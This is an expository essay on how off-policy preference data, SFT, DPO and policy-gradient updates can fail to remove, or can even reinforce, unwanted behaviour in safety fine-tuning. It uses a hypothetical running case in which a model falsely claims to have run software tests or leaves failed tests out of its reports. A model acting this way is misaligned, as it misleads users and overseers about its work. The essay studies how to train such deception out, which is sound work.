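# Off-policy preference data in safety fine-tuning and the risk of reinforcing unwanted behaviour

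## How preference data trains a model, and whose answers it contains

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Post-training also includes safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to avoid unwanted behaviour. Much of safety fine-tuning uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled.

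Often the model in training did not write either answer. The answers may come from an earlier version, another company's model, or a person. Researchers call such data off-policy. Training on it is common and has produced many good models. But an update that would have improved the older model may do nothing for the newer one, or make it worse. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that training on a fixed dataset can "reinforce undesirable behaviors" already present in the initial model or in the model that wrote the data.

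### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model generates a response one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the response ends. The same prompt can therefore yield different responses on different runs. A policy is the model viewed as a function that takes a prompt $x$ and returns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for every possible response $y$. The current policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model at the current point in training, with weights $\theta$ that change at every training step.

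The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such products are tiny. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4\times10^{-20}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −44.6. Log-probabilities of responses are negative in practice, and a number closer to zero means a more likely response.

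Any single long response is very improbable, so a behaviour has to be a property of a great many responses. If a model deceives on 2% of runs of some prompt, the probabilities of all its deceptive responses to that prompt add up to 0.02. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a safety audit using a fixed, labelled pair of candidate answers cannot in general show how often the model does something when left to itself, because the pair is not a sample of what the model would write. Training on fixed pairs has the same limitation, since the update acts on two particular texts and the developer hopes that the probabilities of similar responses change with them.

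### From imitation to preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to change a policy. The developer collects responses worth copying and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

the average negative log-probability of those responses. A step of training raises the probability of the given response token by token, the clumsy tokens along with the good ones. SFT has no means of marking a response as one to avoid.

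Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three phases. Developers first run supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They usually assume, following Bradley and Terry, that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last phase, the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.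 It equals a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales them to sum to one. Solving that relation for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and a difference of rewards is all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

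$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually made at the start of training. The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since that copy was made.

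Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40. Before training, the current policy is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx0.69$. Some steps later, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 to −48, and the rejected one's has fallen by 5 to −45. The gap between the log-ratios is now 7, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)\approx0.40$. Only this gap enters the formula, so the loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 10.

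The constant $\beta$ sets how far the policy has to move before the loss approaches zero. To raise $\sigma$ to 0.95, the gap must widen by about 29 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about 290 when it is 0.01. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it move further away and can lead to over-optimisation. Published settings vary considerably. The experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) used 0.01, which constrains the model only loosely, and took a new reference model at the start of each round of training.

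The formula contains no term for who wrote $y_w$ and $y_l$. A policy assigns a log-probability to any text, including text it would never produce, so the formula can be computed as easily on someone else's answers as on the model's own. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss (a close relative of DPO) and the set of hyperparameters the same and varied only the source of the responses, and the results still differed.

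### From the model's own answers to a stranger's

Preference data are on-policy when the developer samples the responses from the current policy, and off-policy when the responses come from any other source. Off-policy responses vary widely in how much they differ from what the current policy would produce.

The responses closest to a model's current behaviour are those it has just written. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample two responses from the model at every training step, have a second language model pick the better one, and apply an ordinary DPO update to the pair.

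Responses that a model generates under one prompt are off-policy when the same model is trained on them under another. In context distillation, which *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* takes as its starting point, developers add instructions to the prompt when generating data and remove them for training. A response that was likely with the instructions may be quite unlikely without them.

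Recent checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, come next. Some developers accept a small lag on purpose. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new samples while the learner trains on slightly older ones, because waiting wastes computing time. Answers from the previous generation of the product are further off-policy, and answers from an unrelated model are further still. The makers of the open model Olmo 3 took chosen answers from one outside model and rejected answers from a much weaker one. Answers written by people are the furthest off-policy, and their phrasing may not match any model's. Real datasets mix these sources. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling five responses from the model's own SFT checkpoint for each of about a million conversations, pooling them with reference answers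 from elsewhere, and favouring the model's own in case of a tie.

This order is a rule of thumb. A person's one-line answer to a factual question may match the model's word for word, while last month's checkpoint may write in a style that later training removed. The scale is meant to approximate the probability that the current policy gives to the text. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that misread images, defines a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small constant. This is sensible, but the constant is hard to choose because a typical 200-token response of the model's own can have a probability of $10^{-20}$, so a threshold that suits short answers would exclude most long ones.

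People who buy data use "on-policy" even more loosely. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that in preference work the term often means only that the responses come from the current family of models. By that standard, responses from last year's model might count as on-policy. The strict meaning is more useful for understanding what an update does to this year's model.

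Stale data are off-policy data from an earlier version of the model or from the system it replaced. *StalePO* (2026), a paper on machine translation, defines the term more exactly. A dataset is stale if, in a fair share of its pairs, the chosen response is better than the current model's own output on a few dimensions of quality and worse on all the others. The paper's old data are translations from an earlier system, in which human editors fixed particular errors and left the rest unchanged. Something similar could easily happen with safety data, where a corrected reply may be more honest than what the new model would write but worse in every other way.

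Preference data can also become off-policy while the dataset stays the same. Guo and colleagues distinguish two shifts. The first is present from the start, when the model that wrote the pairs differs from the model about to train on them. The second grows during training, because each update changes the policy but not the dataset. Developers can reduce the first shift by running SFT on the dataset beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues recommend doing this on the chosen responses when the model that wrote the pairs is not available. It does not address the second shift. Even PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, makes several updates on one sample before it draws another. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that PPO filters out responses on which the current policy and the sampling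 policy have drifted too far apart.

It is less clear how much the drift matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that as training goes on the model comes to write text that looks nothing like the training pairs, which seems too strong for a short run with a large $\beta$. But in a long run on a summarisation task, Guo and colleagues saw the win rate of DPO on fixed data drop sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the version with fresh samples kept improving. People labelled the fixed data and a language model labelled the fresh samples, so the drift may not explain the whole difference. Tang and colleagues offer cleaner evidence that drift matters. Among the changes they made to fixed datasets, generating responses close to the starting policy was one that reliably helped. Both results concern the general quality of answers, and neither shows whether a particular bad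 habit grew or shrank.

### Why old transcripts stay in use

Even if fresh data are better, developers often train on old data to save money, which is a good reason when the labels come from people. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about \$500,000, with delivery over some six weeks. Vendors have a limited supply of skilled annotators and book them weeks ahead. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators needed 56 seconds on average to judge which response was less harmful, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasons. Labelling 10,000 pairs would therefore take roughly 156 hours, or 1,000 hours with explanations. A company that replaces its model several times a year will not want to pay for new labels each time. *StalePO* also gives cost as the reason for using old data in translation, where a service may handle millions of segments a month.

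The argument is much weaker with machine labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the estimated cost of commissioning a human dataset, at least \$60,000, with that of a pipeline in which a small model writes the conversations and a larger one labels them. The pipeline costs one to two cents per pair, so 10,000 new pairs would cost \$100 to \$200. Those prices are for helpfulness and summarisation. Deception is probably harder to label, since it requires knowing what was true and sometimes what the model had done, but the price difference is large enough to pay for a good deal of extra checking.

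A better reason to use older data is that the unwanted behaviour may be rare. Suppose the current model deceives in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who wants 1,000 fresh examples must generate about 100 million conversations. At a cent each, that costs about a million dollars, and someone still has to find the deceptive ones. Last year's logs may hold thousands of examples that users and reviewers have already found.

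A developer can also reuse the old prompts and discard the old answers. OpenAI did something like this for InstructGPT, which it trained on prompts that users had sent to earlier versions. This works well for single questions. In a long conversation, however, the prompt for the last reply includes all the earlier turns, half of which the old model wrote. The final answer is then on-policy, but it may respond to a situation the new model would never have got into.

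Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, collecting new preferences in each. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the reward model learned from all the available preference data, but DPO used only the latest batches. Not all developers use DPO now. Lambert thinks DPO on fixed data produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to do something stronger. Some recent recipes still use DPO, including those for Olmo 3, LFM2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

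### One developer's decision

Suppose a developer's model from last year sometimes deceived its users. In several thousand logged transcripts, it told a user that it had run software tests when it had run none. Reviewers marked each of these replies as rejected and paired it with a more honest one, which they wrote themselves or took from another sample. The developer now suspects that its new model has a related fault and would like to train the new model on the old pairs.

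Last year's model wrote the rejected replies, but the new model may rarely say such things. It might instead deceive users by running the tests and leaving the failures out of its report. The chosen replies may not be good examples either because, as Lambert points out, a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown beside it. A reply that admits the tests never ran but assures the user that the code is surely fine would win against an outright lie, and the new model might already do better than that on its own. So even if all the labels are correct, the developer still does not know whether a training step on these pairs makes deception more or less likely in the new model's own replies.

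## Error-correcting and reinforcement-like updates

Whether training on an earlier model's transcripts helps the current model depends partly on the update rule. The size and direction of an error-correcting update depend on the difference between a target and what the current policy does, so the update shrinks to zero as the two converge. A reinforcement-like update makes a sampled response more or less likely according to its score. These labels are not a standard taxonomy, and some common methods fall between them.

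These two kinds of update match two older ideas in learning theory fairly well. Thorndike's law of effect, from the early twentieth century, holds that animals come to repeat actions that lead to satisfying results, so an animal has to perform an action before anything can strengthen it. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960 for simple artificial neurons, changes each connection in proportion to the gap between the desired output and the actual one. The Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972, which Schwartz (2020) covers in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same idea to Pavlov's experiments. An animal's expectation of food changes by a fraction of the gap between the food it gets and the food it expected, so a dog that fully expects food at the sound of the bell learns nothing from one more pairing.

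### The two gradients

A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It is easier to see how training works by pretending that the model picks a whole response from a short menu, with one logit for each response. The log-probability of response $y$ is then $z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to any logit is

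$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=y] - \pi_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for response $y$ and 0 for every other response.

SFT raises $\log\pi_y$ for a demonstrated response, so this derivative is also the push SFT gives each logit. It equals the target (1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for the rest) minus the predicted probability. The pushes add up to zero, and *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes such updates as a zero-sum game. If response $i$ makes up a fraction $q_i$ of the dataset, its average push is $q_i - \pi_i$. This is zero when the policy matches the data, so SFT is error-correcting in the exact sense.

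Reinforcement learning instead tries to raise the average score of the model's own responses, $J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

In practice, algorithms subtract a baseline from the score, often the average score for the prompt. The result is the advantage $A(y)$, which measures how much better a response did than expected. One sampled response then changes logit $i$ by $A(y)\,(\mathbf{1}[i=y]-\pi_i)$. This differs from the SFT update only in the multiplier $A(y)$ and the requirement that the model itself generate $y$. The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE.

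Suppose a model can give only two responses, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$. SFT on the good response pushes its logit up by $1-p$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the good response, 0 for the bad one and no baseline gives the same push, but only when the model samples the good response, so the expected push is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the good response | SFT push | Expected on-policy push |
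|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

SFT makes its largest updates where the model is furthest from the target, whereas on-policy reinforcement can use a good response only if the model produces it. If that response has a probability of 0.01, the model produces it about once in a hundred tries. That try gives an update of 0.99, as large as SFT's, and the other ninety-nine give none. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a more general result for a model whose responses succeed, fail, or fall back on something worth partial credit. As the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the policy gradient shrinks towards zero, even if that outcome is failure. So a model that deceives on nearly every run learns very little from rewards for honesty, and a developer would do better to train it on some honest replies first.

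An SFT example also moves the model more when the rest of the model's probability is concentrated on one alternative response. *Logit Dynamics* shows that the overall size of a softmax update grows as the policy becomes more concentrated. If the demonstrated response has probability 0.01 and a single alternative has the other 0.99, the vector of pushes has length 1.40. If thousands of alternatives share the 0.99, the length is about 0.99.

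That confidence may be justified. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a model may give a demonstrated token low probability because it is unsure and has something to learn, or because it prefers a sound alternative to a poor demonstration. SFT pushes the model toward the demonstrated token equally strongly in both cases.

An error-correcting update therefore makes a model worse if the model is already better than its target. In the earlier example, the chosen reply admits the tests never ran but vouches for the code. Suppose the new model would give that evasive reply 5% of the time and a frank one 95% of the time. SFT on the evasive reply pushes it up by 0.95 and the frank one down by 0.95. If 90% of the replies in the dataset were frank, SFT would still push the frank reply down, by 0.05 at first, until the model gave the evasive reply 10%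 of the time, as often as the data does.

Many recent methods give each demonstrated token its own weight in the SFT loss. Li and colleagues show that this cannot fully solve the problem, because a weight that is zero or positive can shrink or enlarge the push towards a token but cannot reverse it. The blog post *SFT is bad RL* suggests multiplying by an advantage instead, so that a model copies a mediocre example only while it performs worse than the example. On-policy reinforcement already has this property. Its expected push on response $i$ is $\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's current average score, so a mediocre response is reinforced only while it scores above that average. This protection depends on the accuracy of the scores.

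These pushes all act on logits, but a real training step changes weights that every response shares, so making one response more likely can also make others more or less likely, even if they appear nowhere in the data. Li and colleagues likewise note that their result describes the direct effect of a demonstrated token and does not rule out indirect effects through shared weights.

### DPO corrects the margin

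DPO has features of both kinds. Its loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where the margin $m=\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so a step downhill on the loss moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is a reinforcement-like update with a score of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The factor in front of it is an error, because DPO treats the model as a classifier that gives the chosen response a probability $\sigma(\beta m)$ of being the better one. The target probability is 1, so the error is $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, which equals $\sigma(-\beta m)$. This error weights the update. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.33 at a margin of 7 and 0.05 at a margin of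 29. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

However, DPO corrects errors in the margin rather than in the model's behaviour. When the reference model is a copy of the current policy, the margin is zero for every pair, so every pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(0)$, or one half. For example, two models might train on the same pair of an honest reply and a lie. The first gives the lie a log-probability of −40 and the honest reply −50, so it is about 22,000 times likelier to write the lie. The second gives the lie −90 and the honest reply −35, so it would practically never choose the lie over the honest reply. Both start with a weight of one half, and in both the honest reply's log-probability has to rise by 29 relative to the lie's before the weight falls to 0.05.

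When the model chooses from a menu of whole responses, subtracting the two gradients cancels the $\pi_i$ terms and leaves $\mathbf{1}[i=w]-\mathbf{1}[i=l]$. The first step therefore raises the chosen response's logit by $\beta/2$ and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, whatever their current probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, the push is 0.05 whether the chosen response has a probability of 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99. In real text, the terms cancel only up to the first token where the two responses differ, because after that the model is predicting from two different contexts. Each later token of the rejected response gets a downward push of $1-\pi$ times the weight, which is greatest for tokens that already have low probability. This can move probability to responses outside the pair, which researchers call squeezing.

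A developer who still has last year's model could use it as the reference. Suppose the honest reply has a log-probability of −50 under both models, while the lie's log-probability has fallen from −40 under the old model to −70 under the new one. The margin is 30 before training starts, so the pair gets a weight of only 0.05. But using the old model as the reference also ties the new model to it.

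DPO can also widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses without teaching the chosen behaviour. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, researchers report that they tried and failed to teach a model to talk like a pirate, using pirate speech in every chosen response and ordinary speech in every rejected one. This was a single informal attempt, and poor settings may explain the failure. But the DPO formula allows for such a result, because a model can widen the margin by making the particular ordinary replies in the dataset less likely, and then answer in some other ordinary way.

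### Why negative examples need fresh samples

The second half of the law of effect is that actions with bad results become rarer. In on-policy training, this effect limits itself. If the bad response on the two-item menu scores −1 and the good one scores 0, the good one's logit rises by $p$ each time the model samples the bad one. This happens with probability $1-p$, so the expected increase is again $p(1-p)$. As the bad response dies out, the model stops sampling it, so the penalties stop too.

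If the bad response comes from a file, the number of penalties doesn't fall as the model improves. The push in favour of the good response is $p$, so it is 0.01 when the model is nearly always bad, 0.5 in the middle and 0.99 when the model is nearly always good. These are the SFT figures in reverse order. An update that penalises a stored response therefore pushes hardest when there is least left to correct, and it has no target at which it stops.

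Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, work out what this does over a whole run. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the data, and let scores be +1 or −1. Using REINFORCE on such data without any correction amounts to maximising

$$\sum_{y\in\text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\in\text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y).$$

The sum over good responses is largest when the policy matches the good part of the data, so that part of the update is error-correcting. The sum over bad responses has no upper limit, because training can always increase the total by pushing the probability of a single bad response closer to zero, which drives the logits towards minus infinity. Changing the baseline does not really help. On-policy, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but on stored data it adds a pull towards the data or a push away from it. To guarantee stability,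 the baseline generally has to be low enough that no score is negative, but the algorithm then stops treating bad examples as bad.

A standard correction for off-policy data is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. This recovers the on-policy gradient on average. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes, though, the raw ratios can become unstable when the two policies drift apart. They also nearly erase good responses that the current policy rarely gives, which are often the ones most worth learning. Le Roux and colleagues therefore apply the ratio only to bad responses and cap it at 1:

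$$\sum_{r(y)\ge 0}\mu(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{r(y)<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Good responses get an ordinary SFT update, and bad ones affect training less as the model stops giving them. If a lie had a log-probability of −40 under last year's model and −60 under the new one, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, so it has almost no effect on the update. Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective has an upper limit, and that it would have none if the weight on bad responses could not fall to zero.

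The tapered rule was tested on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and each method then made a single pass over the scored solutions with no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its output was degenerate text that lacked even the phrase meant to introduce the answer. PPO soon stopped improving because its filter excluded most of the responses. DPO did better, and the tapered rule did best. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but ended well below the tapered rule, so the wrong solutions were also useful for training. Accuracy on both GSM8K and a harder set of problems was highest when correct solutions carried only 10–20% of the effective weight.

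These results show that bad examples become dangerous as the policy moves away from them, even though the model wrote every solution itself at the start of the run. Transcripts from last year would already be further from the policy when training began. However, the failure was a general breakdown, which a developer would notice at once. The experiment did not measure whether penalising one kind of error made another kind more common.

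Osband (2026), in *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*, traces the harm to the same source, "negative learning from surprising data", meaning penalties for responses the current policy would hardly ever give. When a policy is nearly right, each such penalty produces a large gradient almost at right angles to the direction of improvement. If stored data contain many of these penalties, they overwhelm the useful signal. Osband therefore multiplies each update by $\sigma(A\ell)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\ell=-\log\pi$ is the surprise of the response under the current policy. For an advantage of −1, this factor is $\pi/(1+\pi)$, so a bad response with a probability of 0.01 keeps about 1% of its original update, roughly the weight it would have under on-policy sampling. A good response with the same probability and an advantage of +1 keeps 99%. The method suits old logs because it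 doesn't require the probability that the old model gave to each response.

Osband tested this on handwritten digits, with a network that learned only from whether its guesses were right. When a copy of the network from 1,000 steps earlier made the guesses, plain REINFORCE still had 90% error, which is chance level for ten digits. Exact importance sampling reduced the error to about 8%, and Osband's rule reduced it to about 2%. Importance sampling had about 3% error even with almost no delay, so changing how the update treated failures helped more than using fresher data. Digit recognition is very different from dialogue, but Osband also got about a tenth of the error of standard methods on a small task that required a transformer to reverse a sequence of tokens.

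Some training runs on larger language models also tolerate surprisingly stale data. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Developers usually make about four updates on a batch of responses before sampling again, but Tian and colleagues made 1,024. When they loosened GRPO's limits on off-policy updates, the model learned well from the old responses for a while and then collapsed. Before each collapse, the responses with negative advantages (below-average scores) had become far less likely than when the model wrote them.

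To find the tokens responsible, Tian and colleagues marked those in low-scoring responses whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing only the marked tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but removing everything after the first marked token in a response did. Those later tokens could still be fairly likely given the preceding text, so they got strong updates even though the current model would no longer write that opening. Dropping every low-scoring response that contained a marked token let training match or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, in about two-thirds of the time on average. This matters for long safety transcripts because, if the new model would have diverged from the old one in the second sentence, every penalty after that sentence applies to a context the new model does not reach.

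Developers could also drop bad examples altogether. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that updating only on responses with positive advantages did as well as the usual methods when those were stable, and clearly better when they collapsed. Le Roux and colleagues, however, found that leaving out the bad examples hurt performance. The results may differ because the teams used different tasks and sampled new responses at different rates. Dropping bad examples has a further drawback for safety data, since they are often the reason for keeping the transcripts.

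### Is SFT a form of reinforcement?

Several papers argue that SFT is itself a policy gradient, which would seem to undermine the distinction. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update as an average over the model's own samples. If $y^*$ is the demonstrated response, then

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

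This has the form of a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the demonstration is rewarded. The reward is $1/\pi(y^*)$, so it is larger when the demonstration is less likely. Wu and colleagues regard this weighting as a distortion that makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives the same reward for single tokens.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's SFT loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the $1/\pi$. In the two-response example, this changes the SFT push from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same as the on-policy push. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. The model's average score was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after SFT and 31.6 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

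As the table above would suggest, Dynamic Fine-Tuning failed on factual questions. On the Natural Questions dataset, it lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%. When a model has not learned a fact, it gives the right answer a low probability, so the method gives that answer a low weight. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method tends to reinforce answers the model already treats as likely. They also tried weighting each solution by the probability of the whole text, which is the closest match to true on-policy reinforcement. The average score hardly moved, at 15.8, because the probability of a complete solution is so small that it leaves almost no training signal.

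The algebra is correct, but it blurs the distinction between SFT and reinforcement less than it seems to. An ordinary reward stays the same as the model learns, whereas the "reward" of $1/\pi$ changes at every step in just the way needed to cancel the effect of sampling, and that effect is what makes reinforcement behave differently from SFT. The rewriting also leaves open what the correction should be. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 and a baseline of zero, but then sets the baseline to the model's current success rate, so that questions the model already answers well count for less. Dynamic Fine-Tuning does nearly the opposite by reducing the weight of tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

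The two kinds of update also converge to different policies. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that the target of each Dynamic Fine-Tuning step is the data distribution multiplied by the current policy, so the target moves whenever the policy does. If every step reached its target, the policy after $k$ steps would be proportional to the initial policy times the data distribution to the power $k$. Suppose 60% of the data continue a sentence with one token and 40% with another, and the model starts out evenly split. SFT converges to a probability of 60% for the more common token, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives it 98% after ten steps that each reach their target, and approaches 100% with more. Real steps are far smaller, but Hu and colleagues saw the same rapid concentration on the top token when they tracked token probabilities in training runs.

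Hu and colleagues also analysed weights that come from a frozen model. The target is then fixed at the data distribution multiplied by the frozen model's probabilities, rather than the data distribution alone, so the update is error-correcting again. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, which depends on whether the update has a fixed target and whether its size depends on the model's own probability of giving the response.

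### What a reward strengthens inside the model

So far we have treated a response as a single option among several. In a real network, many internal computations contribute to each token, and an update changes some of them more than others. In the 2022 Alignment Forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that people should think of reward as strengthening the computations behind an action. In Turner's example, a robot gets a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led it to do so, such as a routine that spots rubbish and reaches for it, without necessarily making the robot want reward.

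The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* gives a smaller example. A network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left of two levers because that lever gives more reward. If the rewards are swapped after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left lever, because the old rewards shaped a habit and the network cannot respond to the new ones.

The mathematics partly supports this picture. In an ordinary network layer, the gradient for a connection is its input activity multiplied by the error signal at its output, so if a feature is inactive while the model processes a text, the connections leading out of it get no gradient from that text. Turner later softened the claim, adding that reward is not generally limited to strengthening existing computations. Training can also build new ones, though Turner expects this to be easier where the model already has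 related concepts. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, but SFT and DPO also use $\nabla\log\pi$, so the reasoning should apply to them too.

When the current model wrote a response, training on it largely adjusts the computations that produced it. Training on an older model's response may adjust different ones, because it changes whatever the current model uses to predict the text. For example, the older model may have written that all the tests had passed because it lost track of what it had run. The current model may keep track correctly and give the sentence some probability only because users like good news. Penalizing the sentence would then weaken something other than the fault that produced it, and might leave the current model's habit of omitting failed tests untouched.

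Chosen replies raise the same difficulty. The half-honest reply might be likely under the new model because it admits that the tests never ran, or because it ends by reassuring the user. An update that makes the whole reply more likely could strengthen either tendency, and the label "better" does not determine which. Turner's argument is a reason to expect this problem, but not an estimate of how often it happens or how large the effect is.

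## The argument that old transcripts can reinforce the behaviour

A reply can win its comparison and still be worse than what the current model would have written. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, put this in marks out of ten. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to score 8 and the rejected ones 6, a model that usually scores 9 may get worse when training makes the chosen answers more likely. For the developer with last year's deceptive transcripts, the argument runs as follows:

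1. Each chosen reply is only the better of two that an earlier model gave, so it may still show a mild form of the deception.
2. The new model deceives less often than the old one did.
3. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to what the new model does now.
4. The new model may therefore deceive more after training than before.

The conclusion is only that deception can grow. How likely this is depends on the three premises, and each is open to a reasonable objection.

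### How good the chosen replies are

Reviewers can write the better reply themselves instead of picking between two bad ones. If their reply is fully honest, the argument's first premise no longer holds. This works best when they write from scratch, because reviewers who edit a reply tend to keep much of it, as the translation data in *StalePO* show. *StalePO* measures how many edits it takes to turn one text into another, relative to its length. Professional corrections of an older system's Hindi translations had an average edit rate of 0.43 from the old output and 0.52 from a newer model's output. The correction was closer to the old output in 55% of cases and to the new output in 24%. These figures measure wording rather than faults, but an editor who deletes a false claim about software tests could easily leave the reassuring sentence after it.

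Weak chosen answers are also common in public data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. A weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, so the share of chosen answers that Llama could beat is probably lower. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using the current model's own answer as the rejected one and a stronger model's minimal revision of it as the chosen one. If the revision is sound, the chosen answer improves on what the current model does.

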